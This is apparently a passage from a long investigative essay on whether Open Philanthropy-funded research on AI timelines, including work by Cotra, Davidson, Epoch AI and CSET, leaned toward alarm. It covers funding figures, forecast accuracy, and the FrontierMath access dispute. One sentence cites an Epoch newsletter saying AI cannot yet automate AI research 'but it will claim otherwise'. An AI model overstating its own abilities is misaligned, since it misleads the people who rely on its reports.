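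A suspicious reader might notice that this more alarming report came out two months after ChatGPT, when short timelines had become respectable. The discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a post by Yudkowsky from December 2025, includes a reply from someone who worked on the model. They say that its basic structure existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was all but finished before ChatGPT's release. (Yudkowsky's complaint in that post is that Open Philanthropy let long timelines govern its grants, which several replies dispute.)

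When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers, the median moved to 2030. Most of the thirteen-year difference therefore came from the inputs that Cotra also got wrong.

### What Karnofsky said in public

Cotra and Davidson wrote as individuals, but Karnofsky led the organisation. In 2016 he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and gave this as a reason to make AI a priority. In his 2021 essays on why this might be the most important century in history, he put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

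His probability of transformative AI by 2036 had hardly changed in five years, even though GPT-3 had come out in that time, and his median was a decade later than Cotra's. Yudkowsky recalls that when Open Philanthropy's leaders disagreed with Cotra, they too generally expected later dates.

Karnofsky still relied on her work. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the forecast he found most informative. He told Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that it had influenced his timelines more than anything except his trust in other people's judgement. But he did not treat 2050 as a precise prediction, and he titled another essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

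The forecasts did not contradict what the funder believed. Cotra's 15% by 2036 was consistent with Karnofsky's "at least 10%". A long median also suited his argument, since he had never claimed that transformative AI was likely soon, only that the chance was high enough to prepare for. A critic could reasonably say that Open Philanthropy's employees had confirmed their employer's premise, but not that they had inflated it by much.

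### The forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned

Open Philanthropy also funded a forecasting contest that covered a much shorter period. In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posted questions about how fast AI would improve on standard tests. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool and ran on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accuracy. Open Philanthropy provided the funding before the results were known, and the forecasters had no obvious reason to favor the answers an AI safety funder hoped to hear.

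One question was about MATH, the set of competition problems that also appeared in the XPT. Steinhardt's group had created the dataset, and at least one person had told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for any AI. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted it would reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 prediction was surprisingly high.

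The score in June 2022 was 50.3%. *AI forecasting one year in* reported that AI had reached in ten months roughly the level the forecasters expected after nearly four years. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, they had predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on recognising actions in video, and slower only on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

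Luck exaggerated the miss on MATH a little, since Google's 50.3% came out on the day the question closed. Hypermind's software also kept forecasters from entering very wide ranges on some questions. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that even with better software the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had separately paid the Samotsvety group about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026, with no limits on the range. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

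Forecasters can learn from this sort of error. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that by June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had made predictions a year earlier, soon after the surprise. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the range he expected.

The contest covered test scores and did not address danger. Open Philanthropy's money did produce forecasts of AI progress that were far too low, and Steinhardt publicised the error. But doing so also suited a funder worried about AI, because the news that AI had beaten the experts' expectations probably alarmed more readers than the original forecast had reassured.

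### How the long dates have aged

Cotra was among the first to abandon the 2050 forecast for transformative AI, moving her median to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). According to 80,000 Hours, she went on to lead Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024. She now works at METR.

In a survey at the end of 2024, she overestimated AI's progress in 2025 on almost every test but underestimated the combined revenue of three leading AI companies. She expected it to reach a yearly rate of about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year AI could take over nearly all AI research and development, and a 5% chance that it would outdo the world's leading expert in every field.

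In March she wrote a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because her predictions about software already looked much too conservative. In August she scored ten of her January predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and judged that AI was reaching milestones like these 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, where several systems earned perfect scores at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, but it was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. She added that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, so her list may make AI look more capable than it is. Even so, she wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, "really could be this year".

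Transformative AI as Open Philanthropy defined it has not arrived, so nobody can yet say that the 2050 forecast was wrong. The evidence against it is indirect. The quantities Cotra tried to predict have moved faster than she assumed, and her model and Davidson's give much earlier dates when corrected. This evidence would be decisive only if the framework were right about how computing turns into ability, which nobody has been able to check.

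Forecasters in 2026 still disagree widely. Astral Codex Ten puts the usual range for AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In the spring, the median forecast from FRI's large panel of experts was 2050, the date Cotra has given up, though the panel used a demanding definition and assumed that AGI comes this century. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are at the short end. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model. A few months afterwards, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for a similar milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) covers the year's evidence for faster progress and gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible.

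2036 is the first date that can show much about the accuracy of these forecasts. Cotra gave a 15% chance that the technology would arrive by then, and Davidson gave 8%. If it does, their Brier scores will be 0.72 and 0.85, both bad. If it doesn't, their scores will be 0.02 and 0.01, and the people now forecasting 2030 will have been wrong.

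## Epoch AI's analyses of trends in AI progress

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded since 2022, supplied the data that made Cotra's and Davidson's dates look too late. Epoch collects figures on training compute, chips, data centres and test scores, and publishes them with its own analysis. Some of its researchers have argued that AI will take decades to transform the economy, or that the supply of text for training will run out. Others have reported that progress has sped up and that training runs can keep growing until 2030. The two kinds of argument were about equally common in Epoch's 2025 newsletters.

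### Who pays for Epoch

Epoch grew out of a group of volunteers who began recording details of machine learning models in 2021. It became an organisation in June 2022. Open Philanthropy dates its first grant to Epoch, of $1.96 million, to the same month (*Epoch — General Support (2022)*). In its launch announcement, Epoch mentioned close collaboration with Open Philanthropy and named Davidson as an adviser.

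Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Those from Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving add up to $47.8 million, more than half of it from 2026.

| Year | Grants from Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Total that Epoch reported raising |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.96 million | – |
| 2023 | $7.11 million | over $7 million |
| 2024 | $4.13 million | $7 million |
| 2025 | $8.57 million | $10.3 million |
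| 2026, to October | $26.07 million | – |

The funder supplied nearly all of Epoch's money in 2023 and almost three quarters of it in 2024 and 2025 combined. (The 2024 grant might be from 2025, since Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates the same sum to February 2025.) Its latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. The other donors with published amounts gave about $2.2 million in total, and some, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn, are also known for supporting AI safety.

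Most of this funding was general support, so Epoch chose what to study. The exceptions include $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres and $70,000 to improve a mathematics test. Open Philanthropy said its 2023 grant was meant to help people understand the pace of progress and forecast advanced AI. It didn't ask Epoch to estimate how dangerous AI would be, and Epoch mostly hasn't tried to.

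Epoch also earns money from clients, which have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the British government, the EU's AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch does not publish what they paid, but it raised about $17 million in 2024 and 2025 and lists about $14 million in donations for those years, which leaves roughly $3 million from all clients and small donors combined. It also invests some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it has a small financial interest in the industry's growth.

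The funder also has personal connections to Epoch. Cotra and Davidson are two of the four board members named in Epoch AI (2026). In the same report, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving says Epoch has been "a frequent source of parameter value estimates" for the funder's updated analysis of timelines. A funder that relies on estimates to make decisions has a reason to want them to be accurate, though it could still prefer some research questions to others.

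### The dispute over FrontierMath

Epoch has admitted to mishandling a funding relationship only once, when OpenAI was the funder. In November 2024, Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Two months later, Epoch co-founders Tamay Besiroglu and Jaime Sevilla clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions. OpenAI owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch held back.

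Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems may not have known this. Sevilla, Epoch's director, acknowledged in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch had told only the contributors who explicitly asked, which he called a mistake. He also accepted that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' results on the test, since a company that can see the answers might train on them, deliberately or by accident. The 50 held-back questions allow a partial check, because a model that had memorised the others would do worse on these.

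Epoch promised that in future it would tell all contributors who was paying, keep ownership of new tests, and offer every AI company access on equal terms. By then, OpenAI had also commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 research-level problems. Epoch made two of them public and withheld 20 from OpenAI.

The episode shows that Epoch's funding can affect how much people trust its results, even if nobody alters a number. It gives little support to the alarm charge, because the money came from OpenAI, a company with products to sell. But OpenAI and a funder worried about AI could both benefit from evidence that AI is improving quickly, so OpenAI's money does not offset any bias from Open Philanthropy's.

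### When the text runs out

Language models learn from text that people have written, and the supply is finite. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch first estimated in 2022 when developers would have used it all. They compared the projected growth of training datasets with an estimate of how much data existed, and expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.

Their 2024 revision gave a later date. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the stock of public text was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. If trends continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. They could run out sooner if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, which makes a model cheaper to run.

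The date does not depend much on the 300 trillion estimate. Epoch AI also found that the datasets used for language models were doubling about every six months. At that rate, if the true stock were twice as large, the text would last only six months longer, and if it were ten times as large, another 20 months. A range of six years is 12 doublings, or a factor of about 4,000, which is probably far more than anyone's uncertainty about the stock, so most of the range must come from doubt about whether datasets will keep growing so fast.

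Running out of text would stop AI progress only if developers had no substitute, although people often cited this work as a reason to expect a stall. Developers have since put more effort into training models on problems with checkable answers, where a model can learn from its own attempts. In its 2025 report on AI in 2030, Epoch judged that potential obstacles to further growth, including data, could probably be overcome. The question is still open, and at the start of 2026 Epoch was seeking funding for a study of whether data scarcity would become "a binding constraint".

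### Signed arguments for a slow transformation

The text projections are formal papers, but Epoch's clearest arguments for a slow transformation appeared in its weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. Epoch warns that posts there reflect their authors' views and not necessarily its own, so it would be a mistake to treat them as Epoch's findings, whether they argue for a slow or a fast transformation.

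In April 2025 Ege Erdil, then one of its researchers, published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. Taken literally, the title means 2045 or later. Erdil had set out some of the reasoning in earlier issues. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as moving around a cluttered room, are often hard for machines, while tasks people find hard, such as calculation, are often easy for machines. If so, we can't tell from AI's success at intellectual tasks that look difficult how soon it will manage the rest of the economy's work. Erdil wrote in March that forecasters should study how hard each task fundamentally is, and not just extrapolate from what AI can already do.

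Two months before making his case for long timelines, he wrote a newsletter called *AI progress is about to speed up*, in which he predicted that models trained with more compute than GPT-4 would make major gains in reasoning, coding and mathematics. The two posts are consistent, since AI could master those subjects within a few years and still need decades for everything else. The recent results in mathematics are weak evidence against his longer forecast, because he had expected something like them. Nobody can check the date itself for a long time, but a good test would be whether AI starts doing ordinary work that requires physical skill or months of independent effort.

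Epoch also presented the opposing view. A month earlier, in the podcast episode *Is it 3 years, or 3 decades away?*, Erdil had debated his colleague Matthew Barnett, who had shorter timelines.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argued that most of AI's value would come from its doing many kinds of work throughout the economy. They disputed the common story in which AI first automates scientific research, which then produces a burst of discoveries and growth. They argued that research had contributed only modestly to productivity growth between 1988 and 2020, so speeding it up would do less than people assumed.

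Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year, and research accounts for half a percentage point of that. If AI tripled the contribution from research, growth would rise to 3%. Economists would consider that a big improvement, but it is far from explosive growth. The argument depends on research staying about as productive as it was in the past. If AI made entirely new kinds of discovery possible, the record from 1988 to 2020 would be a poor guide.

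Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) explains that the pace of change depends on whether AI's effects come mainly from automating research or from broad automation. In the first case, AI companies might remove the last obstacle to automating research and then advance very quickly, with effects that are sudden, easy to notice and concentrated in a few places. In the second, the effects would build up over years or decades as one organisation after another adopted AI. This would give governments more warning, though AI would still end up doing most of the work.

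According to Epoch, the first path had not occurred by autumn 2026. In an October newsletter listed by Epoch AI, David Owen and Lynette Bye answered the question of whether AI could automate AI research yet with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". But Epoch found that same month that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. Spending doesn't measure useful research, but this growth suggests that the people best placed to judge these tools wanted far more of them.

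### What Epoch's economists expect of growth

Erdil and Besiroglu's September 2023 paper, *Explosive growth from AI*, is harder to classify than the newsletters. It reviewed the arguments over whether advanced AI could make economies grow about ten times as fast as rich countries do now. An economy growing at 2% to 3% a year would instead grow at 20% to 30%, doubling in size in less than four years.

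The main argument for explosive growth is that an economy could use its extra output to make more computers, whereas it cannot quickly make more people. If AI could do nearly all human work, those computers would add to the labour force and raise output, some of which would pay for still more computers. However, regulation might slow this process, and some parts of production might be hard to automate and hold back the rest. The paper concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

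The finding that 20% growth is plausible tempers the boldest predictions of an economic explosion, but it would look like hype to most economists, who expect no such explosion. Whether it lowers or raises a reader's expectations depends on what they believed beforehand.

Epoch's later work pointed further toward rapid growth. Its GATE model, released in 2025, describes how investment in AI leads to automation, which raises output and pays for more investment. In the model, AI investment can exceed a fifth of yearly output and growth can become explosive, even when investors are uncertain how much work AI will be able to do. Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho wrote in a newsletter that June that growth surged in the model more easily than expected. But GATE can't be used to predict when this would happen. Epoch AI says the model still needs to be calibrated against real data before it could produce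 realistic predictions.

### The smaller training run behind GPT-5

Each numbered GPT model had used far more training compute than the one before, and many people considered this the main reason the models improved. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and three colleagues reported in the newsletter *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that GPT-5 had broken this pattern. They explained that OpenAI had focused on post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems, and had applied it to a smaller model.

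OpenAI had not published the compute figures, so Epoch estimated them. Someone who thinks that scaling has reached its limit could cite the smaller training run as evidence, but Epoch treated it as a temporary choice. Spending on post-training was more efficient for the moment, and Epoch expected the usual growth in training compute to resume with the next model.

Epoch had already rejected the idea that GPT-5 was a disappointment. In August it compared test scores across generations and found that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by a large margin, as GPT-4 had on its predecessor. Companies were releasing models more often, so each new one looked less impressive compared with the last.

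In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a model from the summer of 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimated that training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the record should have been roughly six times higher by then. It is unclear whether companies have slowed the growth of their largest runs or stopped revealing enough for outsiders to estimate them. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since companies have good reason to hide this information from competitors.

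### Results that pointed to faster progress

In August 2024, Sevilla and six colleagues published the report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* They examined four constraints that might stop training runs from growing: electric power, chip manufacturing, data supply, and latency, which is the unavoidable delay as a computation passes through a model and between chips. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030.

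That is 400 times the size of Grok 4's training run. Starting from mid-2025, fivefold growth a year would reach it in early 2029 and fourfold growth in late 2029. If the largest run really was no bigger than Grok 4's in September 2026, growth of about fourfold a year would still reach it by the end of 2030. But the report covered what was physically and commercially possible, and companies may decide not to pay for a run that large. In a more cautious Epoch newsletter in September 2025, Edelman and Ho argued that longer lead times would slow the growth of compute.

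Eleven days after that newsletter, Epoch released *What will AI look like in 2030?*, in which it again judged that the obstacles to growth could probably be overcome. Google DeepMind commissioned and paid for the report, which is one of Epoch's most optimistic accounts of continued growth. Critics who trace alarming claims about AI's speed to Open Philanthropy therefore could not count it as an example.

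The best evidence that progress has sped up comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. AI models soon earn nearly perfect scores on most tests, which then can't distinguish good models from better ones. The index avoids this problem by combining more than three dozen tests. It assigns a difficulty to each test and an ability to each model, choosing the numbers that best fit the scores. It can then compare two models that took different tests by using other models that took both tests. Epoch developed the approach with researchers from Google DeepMind, which also funded the underlying paper.

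In December 2025 Epoch reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. The index has no natural unit, so the claim that the pace nearly doubled depends partly on how its designers set the scale. But an April 2026 report by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry supports the finding. They tested four other measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which they attributed to models trained to reason.

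Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, then the highest on the index.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 show the same trend. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best model solved about 5% of the problems when the test came out in July 2025. By January 2026, the models tested had together solved 17 of the 48 private problems. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro alone reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer measure improvement.

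Part of that rise came from corrections to the test. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcement, notes that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original version and Astra 97.6% on the corrected one, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But faulty problems are unlikely to explain most of the rise. In March, an AI had also solved a problem from a separate Epoch collection of questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer, so its solution could not have come from a leaked answer key.

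### Counting a year of newsletters

Selected examples could easily make Epoch look sceptical or excitable, so it is fairer to judge whether its work is "often deflationary" by classifying everything in one series over a full year. Epoch published 40 issues of *Gradient Updates* in 2025 and gives a title and short summary for each.

A post counts as tempering if its main point is a reason to think that AI's abilities or economic effects are growing more slowly, or are smaller, than people commonly assume, and as accelerating if its main point is a reason to think the opposite. All other posts are neutral, including those that argue about equally in both directions. Five of the newsletters appear in Epoch's year-end list of its most popular work, and their classification also takes into account the explanations in that list.

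| Class | Posts | Titles |
|---|---|---|
| Tempering | 7 | *Most AI value will come from broad automation*; *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*; *Where's my ten minute AGI?*; *How far can reasoning models scale?*; *We didn't learn much from the IMO*; *Compute scaling will slow down*; *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach* |
| Accelerating | 8 | *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*; *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute*; *AI progress is about to speed up*; *AI and explosive growth redux*; *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*; *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*; *The huge potential implications of long-context inference*; *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* |
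| Neutral | 25 | Posts on subjects such as DeepSeek's methods, ChatGPT's energy use and flaws in particular tests |

Several of these labels are debatable. Six of the neutral posts have a tempering side, including the one on GPT-5's training compute and another that said OpenAI could deploy tens of millions of "digital workers", but only for a narrow set of tasks. Relabeling all six as tempering would bring that total to 13, about a third of the year's posts. Titles and summaries can also be blunter than the full text, so reading every post in full would probably change a few labels, but tempering posts would remain a minority unless many labels changed.

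Epoch's data insights, short pieces that present one chart and its main finding, give even less support to the description. Only three of the 38 titles from 2025 clearly report a limit or a slowdown: language models had not solved the hardest problems in school mathematics contests, training runs would probably stop getting longer by about 2027, and biological AI models were growing more slowly than before. At least ten titles report fast growth in revenue, computing power, spending or ability. These titles don't make Epoch deflationary, nor do they make it alarmist, since most of that growth was real and widely known.

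The description "often deflationary" is therefore fair only in a weak sense. Epoch's writers tempered expectations in about one newsletter out of six and raised them slightly more often. Epoch's reputation may come from which newsletters people read. Two of the five on the year-end list tempered expectations, a much higher proportion than in the whole series.

The results were again mixed in 2026. In September David Roodman and Bye reported that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year, faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. In October Epoch AI published a more reassuring result from polls it had run with the polling company Ipsos. American adults were no more likely to report a cyber incident in September than in June, when Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model. This result would have been of little use to a funder hoping for frightening research, though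 a poll like this could miss a small increase and would not pick up attacks on companies.

### What Epoch's leaders have said about AI risk

Epoch takes no position on whether advancing AI is good for the world. Sevilla wrote in June 2025 that his staff were split on the question and that the organisation was "decidedly neutral". It doesn't lobby or recommend policies. It will do work that may speed up AI if the main purpose is to help the public understand AI. Sevilla gave FrontierMath and Epoch's research on scaling as examples.

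Epoch's staff have acted on very different beliefs. Co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Besiroglu and three other employees left to create Mechanize, which makes data for training AI to automate people's jobs. Some people in effective altruism were angry that an organisation supported by safety money had produced such a company. One asked whether Epoch should consider offering to return unspent donations, but did not claim that it had misled anyone.

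In the argument that followed, Sevilla said he would not endanger his family and the current generation to slightly reduce the chance of AI going extremely badly in the long term. He added that the decision should not be his alone. He was objecting to slowing AI down, and did not say that the risk was negligible. Still, many people who work on AI safety would strongly disagree with him, and some critics concluded that existential risk had little influence on how he ran Epoch.

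Coefficient Giving knew all of this when it made its largest grant to Epoch, $22.7 million, in October 2026. Epoch's director had publicly disagreed with much of the field that Coefficient Giving supports, and a funder that picked grantees for sharing its fears would have been more likely to let the relationship lapse. Because the grant shows how the funder acted after that disagreement, it is better evidence that grantees were not chosen for their opinions than any single newsletter that tempered expectations about AI. It is weaker evidence about whether grantees were pressured to reach particular conclusions, because Epoch's data by 2026 showed AI improving faster than before, so the funder was not rewarding Epoch for saying the danger was far away.

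## The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's national-security research

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about twice as much as it has given Epoch. CSET mostly studies AI as a national-security issue. Its researchers write about chips, China, armed forces and skilled workers, and seldom mention human extinction or losing control of AI. CSET's best-known work on AI progress, *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), argued that the computing power used to train leading models could not keep growing at its old rate. Growth did slow, but larger training runs continued to drive progress more than Lohn and Musser expected.

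### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists a founding grant of $55 million over five years, dated January 2019. Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019) reported the launch that March. Jason Matheny, who had run the U.S. intelligence community's research agency, became the first director. His founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

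Open Philanthropy classed the grant under risks from advanced AI because it thought national-security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races and could make both more likely. It wanted officials to have advisers who took those dangers seriously. It also listed doubts about the grant, including that CSET might draw attention to AI and lead to regulation that was "premature and might be harmful". This concern suggests that it was not trying to spread alarm.

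Open Philanthropy also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He went to the White House in 2021, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support that August with $38.92 million over three years. The three grants, including $8 million from January 2021 that Good Ventures describes as general support, total $101.9 million. CSET put the August grant at $42 million, the figure Politico used, and expected it to last through 2025. It's unclear where the extra $3 million comes from.

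All three grants came before the research they funded, and none was for a particular report. A CSET spokesperson told Politico in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor. Open Philanthropy is not among the donors CSET (2026) thanks for gifts made in 2025, though CSET may still have been spending Open Philanthropy money from 2021. The largest donors on that list are Google.org and Craig Falls, who also helped pay for FRI's expert panel.

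### From chips to apprenticeships

CSET published a paper on the importance of AI chips about a year before the pandemic's semiconductor shortages became major news. It now runs a public tool that shows where China has learned to make its own chips and where the United States still leads.

Much of the rest concerns China. In-house translators put Chinese laws, technical standards and industrial plans into English, and analysts have studied technology transfer through Chinese professional associations abroad and American investment in Chinese AI companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Traditional defence companies still led, but newer vendors and research institutions also played a considerable part. Published notices leave out secret purchases, so they are a better guide to who supplies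 the Chinese military than to how strong it is. The chairman of the House committee on China gave the main speech at a conference based partly on the report.

The work on talent ranges from advice on high-skilled immigration to a study of apprenticeships in drug manufacturing. In an April 2025 guide on military use, CSET explains how AI can help commanders make decisions and warns them about biased data and overreliance on automation.

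AI safety is a smaller part of CSET's output. In October 2023, CSET published *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, which said that AI posed new and probably significant risks. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, was based on a closed workshop on how far AI could take over AI research. Like FRI's adversarial collaboration, it recorded experts' disagreements and what new evidence might resolve them.

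### The calculation in *AI and Compute*

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the computing power used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser asked how long that growth could remain affordable.

Lohn and Musser measured computing in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It cost about $450 on one of Google's AI processors. GPT-3 had needed about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, or $1.65 million at that price. Lohn and Musser deliberately used low prices to avoid exaggerating the problem, and thought $4.6 million was probably more accurate. Under the trend, a model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days.

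| Date on the old trend | Cost of training one model | What cost about the same |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | – |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | Over $20 trillion | Everything the United States produces in a year |

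Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the last date in the table would move only to May 2027, because a 1.4-fold yearly saving is small compared with 11.5-fold yearly growth.

Lohn and Musser reached a similar conclusion from the supply of chips. They estimated from Nvidia's sales that about 35 million AI processors went into data centres each year. By December 2025, one model on the trend would have needed every such processor in the world for three years. Even if their estimate was ten times too low, that point would come only a year later. They also described an engineering limit. The largest models no longer fit on one processor, so developers split them across hundreds, and the traffic between processors gets harder to manage as models grow.

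They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest and might already have broken, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the computing power the trend predicted for its release date.

### What happened to the trend

The trend in training compute did break. If it had continued, the largest training run in mid-2025 would have used about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Grok 4's, the largest known run. At Lohn and Musser's prices, Grok 4's run would have cost about $2.6 billion, still less than the table's figure for October 2022.

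However, growth since GPT-3 has still been fast, at about 4.4-fold a year between its release and Grok 4's. The slowdown may also be smaller than the comparison suggests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, says in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that the computing used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. That averages about 4.5-fold a year, so OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time may partly reflect which models it happened to choose.

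Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and on systems designed for one problem, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. They advised governments to attract and train researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power". They also suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had shifted to turning GPT-3 into products. GPT-4 came out fourteen months after their paper, and models trained with hundreds of times more computing than GPT-3 later beat most of the forecasts that Open Philanthropy had paid for.

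They foresaw that better algorithms would matter, but doubted that these could make up for slower growth in computing. One reason was that the computing needed to match the 2012 program AlexNet had fallen only 25-fold by 2018. Cotra relied on similar evidence, and like her they underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Developers also found ways around some of the limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that developers had been making training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, which they can keep doing until a run takes around a year.

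The paper is a case of funded research that made rapid AI progress look less likely. Open Philanthropy did not choose the question, and Lohn and Musser thank outside experts, including Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, but name nobody from the funder. (Their project also had support from the Hewlett Foundation, which awarded it $3 million two months after the paper, according to Hewlett's *Georgetown University*.) But the result did not contradict what people at Open Philanthropy believed, since Cotra's model also assumed that growth in computing would slow. The argument was not new to effective altruists either. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses earlier essays by Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, who both thought the trend was unsustainable.

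In April 2023, CSET researchers published a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* cites the survey as evidence that computing power is less of a bottleneck, and less useful to policymakers as a tool, than people assumed. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* reports that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing.

CNAS, which Open Philanthropy also funded, came to nearly the opposite view from CSET's. CNAS (2024) thought private companies alone could pay for training runs with about a million times GPT-4's effective computing, a measure that accounts for better algorithms. It also wanted governments to use computing as a means of controlling AI, an approach CSET doubted. If Open Philanthropy was pressing its grantees toward one view of AI's pace or governance, it did not succeed with at least one of them.

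### How often CSET writes about catastrophe

*AI and Compute* bears on how fast AI will advance, but most of CSET's work doesn't, and defenders of that work rely on what it leaves out. A sample of 34 publications from 2025, mostly from March, April and late July to December, gives some idea of how much it leaves out.

An item counts under "loss of control" if its title or summary concerns human extinction or AI that escapes or resists human control. It counts under "other harms" if it concerns damage from AI, such as cyberattacks, accidents, bias or loss of privacy. A rival army's use of AI alone does not count as a harm. The count excludes the annual report.

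| Class | Reports and data pieces | Translations and guides to them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other AI harms | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Neither | 11 | 15 | 26 |

The only item in the first row is a Chinese translation of a CSET blog post about how to make use of AI agents that misbehave. The four reports in the second row include two on cyberattacks and one, from CSET's October list, that groups real AI incidents by six ways that harm comes about. The items in the last row range from a map of space debris to CSET's study of how scientists use open language models.

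Summaries can leave out relevant content. For example, a report that compares five proposals for governing advanced AI counts as neither, though the proposals may well discuss catastrophe. Moving it and a few others to the first row would still leave that row small. The choice of year also matters a little, because *When AI Builds AI* reports on a workshop held in July 2025 but came out in January 2026.

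### What the silence can show

These numbers are enough to refute the claim that everything Open Philanthropy funds is alarmist, but they don't show that the risk from AI is low. A study of Chinese defence contracts doesn't address the chance of extinction, so it would read the same whether its researchers put that chance at 0.1% or 50%. Counting it as a second reassuring result alongside the XPT's 0.38% would be a mistake.

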